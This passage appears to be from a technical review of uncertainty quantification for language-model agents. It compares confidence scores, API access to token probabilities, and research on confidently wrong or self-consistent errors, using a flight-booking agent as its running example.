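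The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero when they are equal.

If there is only one right answer, the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to that answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers gives the right one at most 50%, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy is a weaker guarantee of low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong, but this can't happen often if its average loss is low. This explains why entropy-based scores do well on ordinary trivia questions.

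The guarantee disappears when there are several right answers. If a model assigns 50% probability to each of two drugs, its epistemic uncertainty is zero when the true distribution is also 50/50, but 1 bit when only one drug is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no score calculated from them alone can distinguish the two. Ensembles have a similar problem. If one model is certain of the first drug and another is certain of the second, their disagreement is 1 bit even when the true split is 50/50 and their average matches it exactly.

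To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions by counting how often each answer occurs with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, giving probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. They annotated 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how well each score ranked questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, on the same scale as AUROC. Ranges cover the six models.

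| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeating the question with earlier answers | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

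The ensemble did consistently well on trivia but no better than guessing on MAQA. Repeating the question did little better, although Yadkori and colleagues had designed that method for questions with several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores were even higher when epistemic uncertainty was lower. The proof doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's activations and not just its answer probabilities. Probes failed in the experiments, but better-trained ones might do better.

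The weakest part of the test is its true distribution, which is based on how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers when a model is asked for a component of the fire triangle. A model that always answers "heat" is therefore never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is enormous by this measure because it gives almost no probability to fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions in other text collections, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. An agent also often needs only one answer that works, whereas their scores test whether a model has learned the full range of answers.

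Other experiments suggest that plain errors are also harder to detect when a question has several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that such questions raise the uncertainty scores of correct answers, so the scores overlap more with those of wrong answers. Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect, because a model may settle on one reading and answer with apparent confidence, which makes its scores lower than for wrong answers. If it always takes "Portland" to mean the city in Oregon, for example, ten sampled answers will agree. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the first of the two datasets, likewise found that AUROC fell more on questions with several right answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous ones.

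*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring a question's ambiguity from its possible readings, without sampling answers to each. Comparing answers can miss an ambiguity when the model lacks knowledge. For example, if a request could mean Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine, and the agent doesn't know the airport in Maine, it may reply "PDX" for both cities, so the answers agree and the request looks clear. Comparing answers can also make a question look more ambiguous than it is, when the model guesses differently each time. Using the readings alone improved the detection of ambiguous questions and used much less computation.

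### How the boundary moves in an agent

The ambiguity in a request like "Book me to Portland" counts as aleatoric uncertainty, which is usually defined as irreducible, yet asking the user one question removes it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to Hou and colleagues, who label ambiguity aleatoric and then suggest asking the user to clarify.

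Kirchhof and colleagues describe two ways to classify such a case. Given only the conversation so far, no model could know which Portland the user means, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the agent can ask, so the uncertainty is also reducible and therefore epistemic. Conversely, uncertainty about the fare rule comes from missing knowledge, but if the airline's website is down and nobody else knows the rule, the agent has to treat the uncertainty as aleatoric.

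Fixing the input before applying the labels preserves the distinction for a quiz question, where the input never changes. But an agent has to decide whether to seek more input, and fixing the input leaves that decision out.

The same difficulty arises with unreliable tools. Suppose a seat-availability tool is wrong 10% of the time and the agent calls it once. The 10% looks like chance. If the errors are independent, the agent can call the tool three times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the tool reads from an outdated copy of the database, all three calls will return the same wrong answer, and the error rate will stay at 10%. Whether repeating the call helps depends on how the tool fails, and the agent can't learn that from the first response.

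Young (2026) proves the objection in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. To apply the construction to airlines, suppose all the training data concern airline A, whose refund decisions are random and unrelated to airline B's rule. B either always or never gives refunds, with equal probability. The mutual information between B's rule and the answer is 1 bit, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic under the standard measure. A single observation of B would remove this uncertainty, but more data about A never will. It is therefore excluded by the standard definition, under which epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more training data.

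Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove, and keeps aleatoric uncertainty as a third category. One could defend the original distinction by taking "reducible" to mean reducible by some data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data someone can get. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) had already noted that reducibility depends on what counts as knowledge.

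The example also shows a weakness of ensembles. Well-trained models would all put the chance of a refund from airline B at 50%. Because they agree, the entropy formula classifies the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, even though checking B's website would resolve it.

### Other ways to classify uncertainty

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way split too crude and sort uncertainty by where it enters the process of generating text:

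- Input uncertainty comes from an ambiguous, incomplete or altered prompt, such as "Book me to Portland".
- Parameter uncertainty concerns the model's weights, and LoRA ensembles are one way to estimate it.
- Token-level uncertainty is the spread of probability over the next token, such as 67% for "12" and 24% for "13".
- Decoding uncertainty comes from the procedure that turns those probabilities into text, including random sampling.

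These sources don't add up to a total, because the input and the parameters both affect the token probabilities, which affect decoding. The scheme is most useful for developers who want to know what a method measures. For example, Ou and colleagues classify semantic entropy under decoding and token-level uncertainty, and clarification ensembling under input and decoding. The scheme is less useful for choosing an agent's next action. Input uncertainty includes both real ambiguity and a model's sensitivity to harmless rewording, and asking the user helps only with the ambiguity. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling, but a model with a false belief about the fare rule will then make the same error every time.

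Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in a further position paper, keep both traditional categories and add uncertainty about the domain.

Kirchhof and colleagues propose three research directions centered on the conversation with the user. The first is underspecification, where the user leaves the task or a necessary detail unclear. For instance, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country. They cite a finding that 56% of test questions in a collection of real Google queries had such ambiguities. More training can't supply information that is missing from the request. The second, interactive learning, covers how an agent chooses follow-up questions and when it stops asking. The third, output uncertainty, concerns what the agent tells the user about any remaining doubt. Instead of saying "70% confident", the flight agent could say that the fare is probably refundable, that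 the airline has two fare types with different rules, and that the booking code would show which one applies.

They accept that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is still useful in training, especially for choosing which new examples to collect, provided that researchers define the terms. They also think numbers are better than explanations when another program has to act on the result.

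### Asking which information would help

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep the word "epistemic" but extend it beyond the model's parameters. For them, uncertainty is epistemic if some available "experiment" can reduce it, and an experiment can be a question to the user, a document search or a change of prompt. If $C$ is what the agent would learn, the expected reduction is

$$I(Y;C\mid x) = H(Y\mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y\mid x,C)\big]$$

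Hou and colleagues use this expression for aleatoric uncertainty. Replacing $C$ with the model's parameters gives the epistemic term of the standard formula. The same calculation can therefore be labelled aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the choice of $C$. The table below applies this calculation to three questions, each with two equally likely answers, assuming that the user knows only their destination and the website lists only the fare rules.

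| Open question | Ask the user | Read the airline's website | Sample the model again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Portland? | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Is the fare refundable? | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Will fog delay the flight next month? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can choose between these actions without deciding whether its uncertainty about "Portland" is epistemic or aleatoric. The objections to the split don't undermine this choice, because it doesn't require separate numbers for missing knowledge and chance. Even a rough sorting of questions by ambiguity can help. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction across models, datasets and uncertainty scores. Predicted ambiguity labels often worked as well as the true ones. Mutual information, which is supposed to account for ambiguity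 already, did very poorly.

Gaining information doesn't always help an agent make a better decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) instead defines uncertainty as the loss that the agent expects, given its beliefs, from the best action available. If the user will buy the ticket whether or not it is refundable, looking up the refund rule removes 1 bit of entropy but doesn't improve the booking.

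The agent also has to estimate the reduction before it receives the reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the language model can simulate possible replies, but a model that has information about only one Portland will estimate little reduction from asking. Lower entropy also doesn't guarantee a right answer, as Zhou and colleagues found with false passages.

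## How are token probabilities turned into a confidence score, and what are the alternatives?

Before an agent can decide whether to ask the user or check a website, it needs some sign that it may be wrong. Token probabilities take the least extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes them as it writes. But a tool call contains many tokens, so the developer has to combine their probabilities into one score, and with some formulas the one token that matters barely affects that score.

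### Six scores for one tool call

Suppose an output has $L$ tokens, and $p_j$ is the probability the model gave to token $j$ after reading everything before it. Four common scores use only these numbers:

$$\text{SP} = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j, \qquad \text{LNSP} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L}, \qquad \text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln p_j\Big), \qquad \text{MinP} = \min_j p_j$$

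Sequence probability (SP) is the probability the model assigns to the exact output text. Its length-normalised form (LNSP) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity (PPL) is 1 divided by that mean, so it gives the same confidence ranking, but lower values mean more confidence. MinP is the lowest token probability in the output.

The other two scores also use the probabilities of tokens that the model could have written at position $j$. If $p_j^{(1)}, p_j^{(2)}, \dots$ are the candidates' probabilities in descending order, the token entropy and the gap between the top two are

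$$H_j = -\sum_k p_j^{(k)} \log_2 p_j^{(k)}, \qquad \text{Gap}_j = p_j^{(1)} - p_j^{(2)}$$

Few interfaces return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, use only the top five candidates for each token. They rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1, compute the entropy, and average it over the output.

Suppose the flight agent's search call has four tokens: the function name at 0.98, the destination at 0.95, the day of departure at 0.40 and a closing bracket at 0.99. A real call also contains field names, quotation marks and commas, so the second row of the table adds sixteen routine tokens at 0.99 each. The third row is a chat message with no low-probability tokens.

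| Output | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Perplexity | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-token call | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| Same call with 16 routine tokens | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| Message of 100 tokens, all at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The routine tokens raise the geometric mean from 0.78 to 0.94, although the agent is no surer of the date. Sequence probability instead falls with every extra token, so the harmless message scores the same 0.37 as the call with the doubtful date. The minimum stays at 0.40 in both versions of the call, but it would also be 0.40 for a message in which the agent was unsure only whether to write "Hi" or "Hello".

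Entropy and the gap depend on the probabilities of the other candidate tokens. Suppose "12" has a probability of 0.40 as the day. If the other candidates are "13" at 0.35 and "21" at 0.25, the gap is 0.05 and the entropy is 1.56 bits. If twelve other days share the remaining 0.60 equally, the gap is 0.35 and the entropy is 3.12 bits. The second case looks more confident by the gap but less confident by entropy. Neither score depends on which token the model wrote. If the model had sampled "21" in the first case, only the token probability would have changed, from 0.40 to 0.25.

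### Which tokens to score

To catch a wrong date, a developer should score the tokens that make up the date. This is fairly easy in a tool call, because a program can split the call into its function name and arguments and score each separately. The brackets and field names then can't dilute the 0.40. Bouchard and Chauhan do this partly, by scoring only the action's tokens and leaving out any reasoning the agent wrote before it.

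Free text has no labelled fields, so some methods weight the tokens instead. Kang and colleagues describe two, MARS and TokenSAR, that raise each token's probability to the power of a weight before multiplying the results together. MARS gives more weight to tokens that directly answer the question, and TokenSAR to tokens that carry more of the meaning. In the 20-token call, equal weights of 1/20 give the geometric mean of 0.94, and putting all the weight on the day gives 0.40.

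A high probability for a reasoning token can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the average probability of certain words straight after a paragraph break. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" averaged 15.4% in traces that reached the right answer and 25.8% in traces that didn't. A confidence score that rises with every token's probability would wrongly count a more probable "Wait" as evidence that the answer is right.

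The informative words also vary with training. "The" was more probable in this model's correct traces than in its wrong ones, but the reverse was true for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size. Three models of different sizes trained with the same recipe had nearly the same informative words. A developer who tunes token weights on one family of models should therefore recheck them before using them on another.

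### The first token of an answer

Within a short answer, the first token often carries most of the doubt. Once an agent has written "Lis", the next token is almost certainly "bon", so averaging the two understates how open the choice of city was. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, score only the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

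$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 K}, \qquad K = 100$$

The score is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. It isn't the probability that the answer is right. The three candidate days at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would score 0.77 with $K = 100$ but only 0.02 with $K = 3$. A developer therefore has to calibrate the score on past results before setting a threshold.

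Gabriel and Wang tested it on three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of short factual questions, without access to documents. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten more answers per question and measured how many agreed with the original. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the models.

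| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement in the first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first-token score's lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so scoring one answer seems to work about as well as generating eleven. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the ten samples mostly reflect a spread already present in the first token's probabilities.

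The result covers small models and short answers in English. It should weaken when an answer can begin in several ways. For example, an agent may put all its probability on one date but split it between answers that start with "12" and "May". Gabriel and Wang suggest that longer, more varied answers explain the smaller gain on TriviaQA.

### Confidence along a reasoning trace

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. By then it has often settled on a conclusion, so the first token of the answer can have a high probability even if the reasoning was poor. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look for doubt in the reasoning itself. Their "token confidence" averages over the $k$ most probable candidates, whichever one the model wrote:

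$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_i^{(j)}$$

This number rises as the distribution becomes more peaked, because the less likely tokens then have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large and negative. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.50 and 0.49 give 0.70.

Averaging confidence over the whole trace could hide a short stretch of low confidence, so Fu and colleagues average over a sliding window, usually 2,048 tokens long. A trace's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of its window averages, or the average over its final 2,048 tokens.

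Confidence scores can improve majority voting, in which a model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer wins. In the offline version of this method, the model finishes all 512 traces, and the system keeps the most confident 10% and weights their votes by confidence. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, scoring each trace by its last 2,048 tokens gave 99.9% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for a plain majority vote and 91.8% for a single trace.

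The online version saves tokens by stopping weak traces early:

1. The model writes 16 complete traces, and the system finds the lowest window of each.
2. The system sets a threshold that only the most confident 10% of these traces pass.
3. The model writes further traces, and the system stops any trace whose current window falls below the threshold.
4. Sampling ends when one answer holds at least 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 traces.

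On the same problems, this version scored 97.9% and used 84.7% fewer tokens than a plain vote, which scored 97.1% in that comparison. Part of the saving comes from the fourth step, stopping once most traces agree, which a plain vote could also do.

Filtering sometimes reduced accuracy. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the offline setting that had produced 99.9% accuracy lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 92.9% to 88.9%. The online version used 76.2% fewer tokens there, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.0%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to traces that were confident but wrong, and suggest keeping 90% of traces as a safer option.

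A later test, reported in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026), suggests that the lowest window may mostly measure how long a trace is. Mallappa sampled 16 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 500 mathematics problems. AUROC here is the chance that a correct trace outscores a wrong one for the same problem. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the lowest window had an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring shorter traces had 0.715. On the easier word problems of GSM8K, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.625 and 0.636. After Mallappa statistically removed the effect of length, the lowest window scored 0.486 on MATH500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, no better than guessing.

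A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest window confidence tends to be lower by chance. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would almost eliminate this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but it drifts slowly. Mallappa followed individual MATH500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens and found that the lowest window confidence fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same traces, it fell by only 0.15.

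This result comes from one small model, with far fewer traces per problem than Fu and colleagues used, so it doesn't overturn their accuracy figures. But they mainly compare their method with other ways of voting, so we don't know whether keeping the shortest traces would have worked as well. That comparison is worth running before adopting windowed confidence, because counting tokens doesn't require probabilities.

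### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True), a method introduced by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, prompts the model to judge whether its own finished answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability of the token "True". If the agent has told the user that the fare is refundable, and the model then gives "True" a probability of 0.35, the score is 0.35, however fluent the answer was. Unlike sequence probability, this score isn't lowered when a fact can be worded in several ways, since any correct wording can be judged true.

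For an agent, Bouchard and Chauhan give the model the transcript up to the final action, the tool descriptions and any rules the agent had to follow, then ask it whether the run succeeded. The model writes only one word, but it has to reread the whole transcript, which can be long.

Verbalized confidence doesn't require token probabilities, because the model writes its confidence as text. In Bouchard and Chauhan's version, the model guesses "Yes" or "No" on whether the run succeeded and gives a probability that the guess is right. A "Yes" at 0.8 becomes a score of 0.8, and a "No" at 0.8 becomes 0.2.

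The stated number is much more informative for some models than for others. In Gabriel and Wang's experiment, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63 for Llama but 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen, where it narrowly beat every other score on TriviaQA. Both of these methods use the model that made an error to detect it, and Kang and colleagues warn that such self-checks may inherit the model's biases.

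### Comparing several answers

Another option is to run the same request several times and count how many results match the original. The temperature has to be above zero for the results to vary, and Gabriel and Wang used 0.7.

Tool calls are easy to compare because their arguments are in named fields. If ten sampled calls are to the same search function, eight with the date 12 May and two with 21 May, agreement on 12 May is 0.8. The comparison has to include the arguments, because comparing only the function names would give an agreement of 1.0.

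Bouchard and Chauhan extend this to whole runs, sampling three extra runs per task. One of their scores compares only the sets of tools used, so it misses a wrong date. Another uses a second language model to read two complete runs and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Repeating a run is practical on a benchmark, but an agent connected to a real airline would buy a ticket on every run, so the developer would need a simulated copy of the booking system.

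Free-text answers need to be compared by meaning. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers into clusters and computes the entropy across the clusters. Two answers usually go in the same cluster if a smaller model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, classifies each as implying the other. Implication in one direction isn't enough, because "refundable within 24 hours" implies "refundable in some circumstances" but doesn't mean the same thing.

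Suppose ten answers to the question about refunds come out as follows:

| Meaning | Sampled wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation for 24 hours | "Yes, within 24 hours" (3), "Free to cancel for a day" (2), "Refundable for 24 hours" (1) | 0.6 |
| No refund | "No, it's non-refundable" (2), "No refunds" (1) | 0.3 |
| Refund minus a fee | "Yes, less a $50 fee" (1) | 0.1 |

With $N$ answers and $|c|$ of them in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy is

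$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} \frac{|c|}{N}\log_2\frac{|c|}{N} = 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

Treating each of the six wordings as a separate answer would give an entropy of 2.45 bits. That figure would be the same if all six wordings meant the same thing, but the semantic entropy would then be zero. This calculation uses the count-based form of semantic entropy, which needs only text. The original form also uses sequence probabilities to weight the clusters.

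Agreement in meaning depends on which answer the agent gives, but semantic entropy is the same for every answer to a question. If the agent told the user "Yes, within 24 hours", agreement is 0.6. If it said "No refunds", agreement is 0.3. Semantic entropy is 1.30 bits in both cases, so it can be used to flag the question as risky but can't help the agent choose between the two replies. Kang and colleagues make the same distinction between scores for a question and scores for a question together with its answer.

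Clustering answers by meaning isn't always worth the extra computation. In Gabriel and Wang's test, agreement in meaning averaged 0.793, barely above the 0.791 for agreement in exact wording, probably because short answers leave little room for paraphrase.

Some methods combine signals. CoCoA, which Kang and colleagues describe, multiplies an answer's improbability by its average dissimilarity to the other sampled answers. An answer with a sequence probability of 0.37 and an average similarity of 0.8 gets an uncertainty of 0.63 × 0.2, or about 0.13.

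| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity, minimum | Probabilities of the written tokens | Almost none | How expected the exact wording was |
| Token entropy, gap, first-token confidence | Probabilities of the top candidates | Almost none | How open the choice was at a given position |
| Windowed confidence | Top candidates throughout the reasoning | Almost none per trace, but voting needs many traces | How peaked the predictions were over a long stretch |
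| P(True) | Probability of one token | One short reply | The model's judgement of a finished answer |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | One short reply | The confidence the model states |
| Sample agreement | Text | Often ten more answers | How often the model repeats an answer |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus probabilities in the original form | Often ten answers and the comparisons between them | How widely the possible meanings vary |

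A developer without token probabilities can approximate P(True) by asking for the true-or-false judgement several times and counting the replies.

### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Commercial interfaces report token probabilities as logarithms, or "logprobs", so a probability of 0.40 appears as −0.92. Several recent models don't return them.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for token log probabilities (logprobs) unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so their token probabilities are unavailable. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but developers must turn off reasoning to get the probabilities. The same rule applies to temperature, so a developer can still send a question to a reasoning model ten times but can't adjust how much the answers vary.

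Tool calls may be even harder to score. OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response* lists logprobs as an optional part of a message's text. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that logprobs disappear when the model calls a function. This report isn't company policy, but developers should test for the problem before building a confidence check on a call's arguments. Bouchard and Chauhan kept the tokens visible by having their agents write each action as ordinary text.

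Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with OpenAI's software through a compatibility layer, which Anthropic intends mainly for testing. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for logprobs and returns only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Anthropic's native interface may not have these limits.

In July 2025, Google added logprobs to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, letting developers see the probability of the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Users have since reported that some newer models don't return them. One post in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, on Google's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in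 the newest Gemini models*, reports the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs. These reports predate Gemini 4, so a developer would have to test that model directly.

With GPT-6 Astra, a developer can therefore use verbalized confidence, sample agreement and the count-based form of semantic entropy, but not scores based on token probabilities. Open-weight models give developers more options. Bouchard and Chauhan obtained the top five candidates for every token from four models hosted by Together AI, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the full distribution.

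## When do confidence scores miss wrong answers?

Token probabilities, sample agreement and semantic entropy all measure how strongly a model favors an answer, so they miss errors when the model strongly favors a wrong one. Suppose the flight agent answers "Yes, within 24 hours" ten times out of ten, but the fare is non-refundable. Agreement is 1.0 and semantic entropy is zero, just as they would be if the answer were correct. Gabriel and Wang warn that their first-token score can't reliably catch confident errors like this either.

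### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger case, in which a model gives a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions:

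1. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with the most probable tokens and five times with random sampling.
2. They asked each question again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test.
3. They collected the new wrong answers and measured certainty by first-token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy.
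4. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had confidence scores above the threshold. A higher threshold would catch more of them but also reject more correct answers, because correct answers often had low scores too.

These errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that produced a confident error with at least one of the two introductions did so with both. For random sets of wrong answers of the same size, the overlap was 8%.

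The Alice and Bob version is a weaker test because a model that answers badly as Bob may just be playing the less capable student. The text contains spelling mistakes, describes Alice as the smarter student, has Bob answer, and recommends guessing. The child's request has none of these features, and about 20% of the base Mistral's wrong answers still exceeded the threshold with that prompt.

Simhi and colleagues also tried filtering out uncertain answers by first-token probability, by entropy and by disagreement between samples. All three methods left many confident errors, and disagreement between samples left the most. The researchers tested no other remedy, but an agent could try asking again without the surrounding conversation, since the models had answered the same questions correctly in a plain format.

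### The same wrong answer in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

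The table shows the AUROC of several scores for separating right answers from each type of error. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions). The researchers trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other.

| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
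| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. When all fifteen samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is about zero. Some right answers vary in meaning across samples, so these consistent errors look safer than the average right answer. The decline for P(True) and the probes is more informative because their definitions don't require it.

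An overall AUROC can hide poor detection of self-consistent errors. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.92 on errors that vary between samples and 0.45 on self-consistent errors, and one error in five is self-consistent. Its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.45, or about 0.83, which looks fairly good.

The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the error is 21%. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8% and the chance of 15 identical errors to 83%.

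When a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, drawing more of them doesn't solve the problem. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated samples as independent draws from a model's answer preferences on each question, which they estimated from other runs. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement behind wrong majority answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on AIME mathematics problems. A stable preference for a wrong answer is therefore often enough to produce a wrong consensus, and extra samples only measure that preference more precisely.

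*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 often repeated the same wrong answer across samples on GPQA Diamond. Fifty-three people on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with slightly higher overall accuracy, reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Both models are now old, and a few of the questions may have wrong answer keys.

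Some of the agreement between samples was due to the order of the options. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. An agent choosing from a numbered list of flights may have a similar bias, which a developer can check for by shuffling the list between samples.

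### Comparing answers from different models

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The last row of the table above shows the results.

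Larger second models helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, with probes trained on the same question set, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.83 to 0.85 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and to 0.88 with a 70-billion-parameter one. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the original model zero weight. Some of the gain may therefore come from the second model's ability to answer more of the questions correctly.

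That method requires access to activations. *Uncovering Confident Failures* (2025) proposed a measure that needs only text, and Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested it on ten tasks. Let $s_{\text{within}}$ be the average similarity among one model's answers, and $s_{\text{between}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Then

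$$\underbrace{1 - s_{\text{between}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(1 - s_{\text{within}})}_{\text{spread within the model}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{within}} - s_{\text{between}})}_{\text{disagreement with other models}}$$

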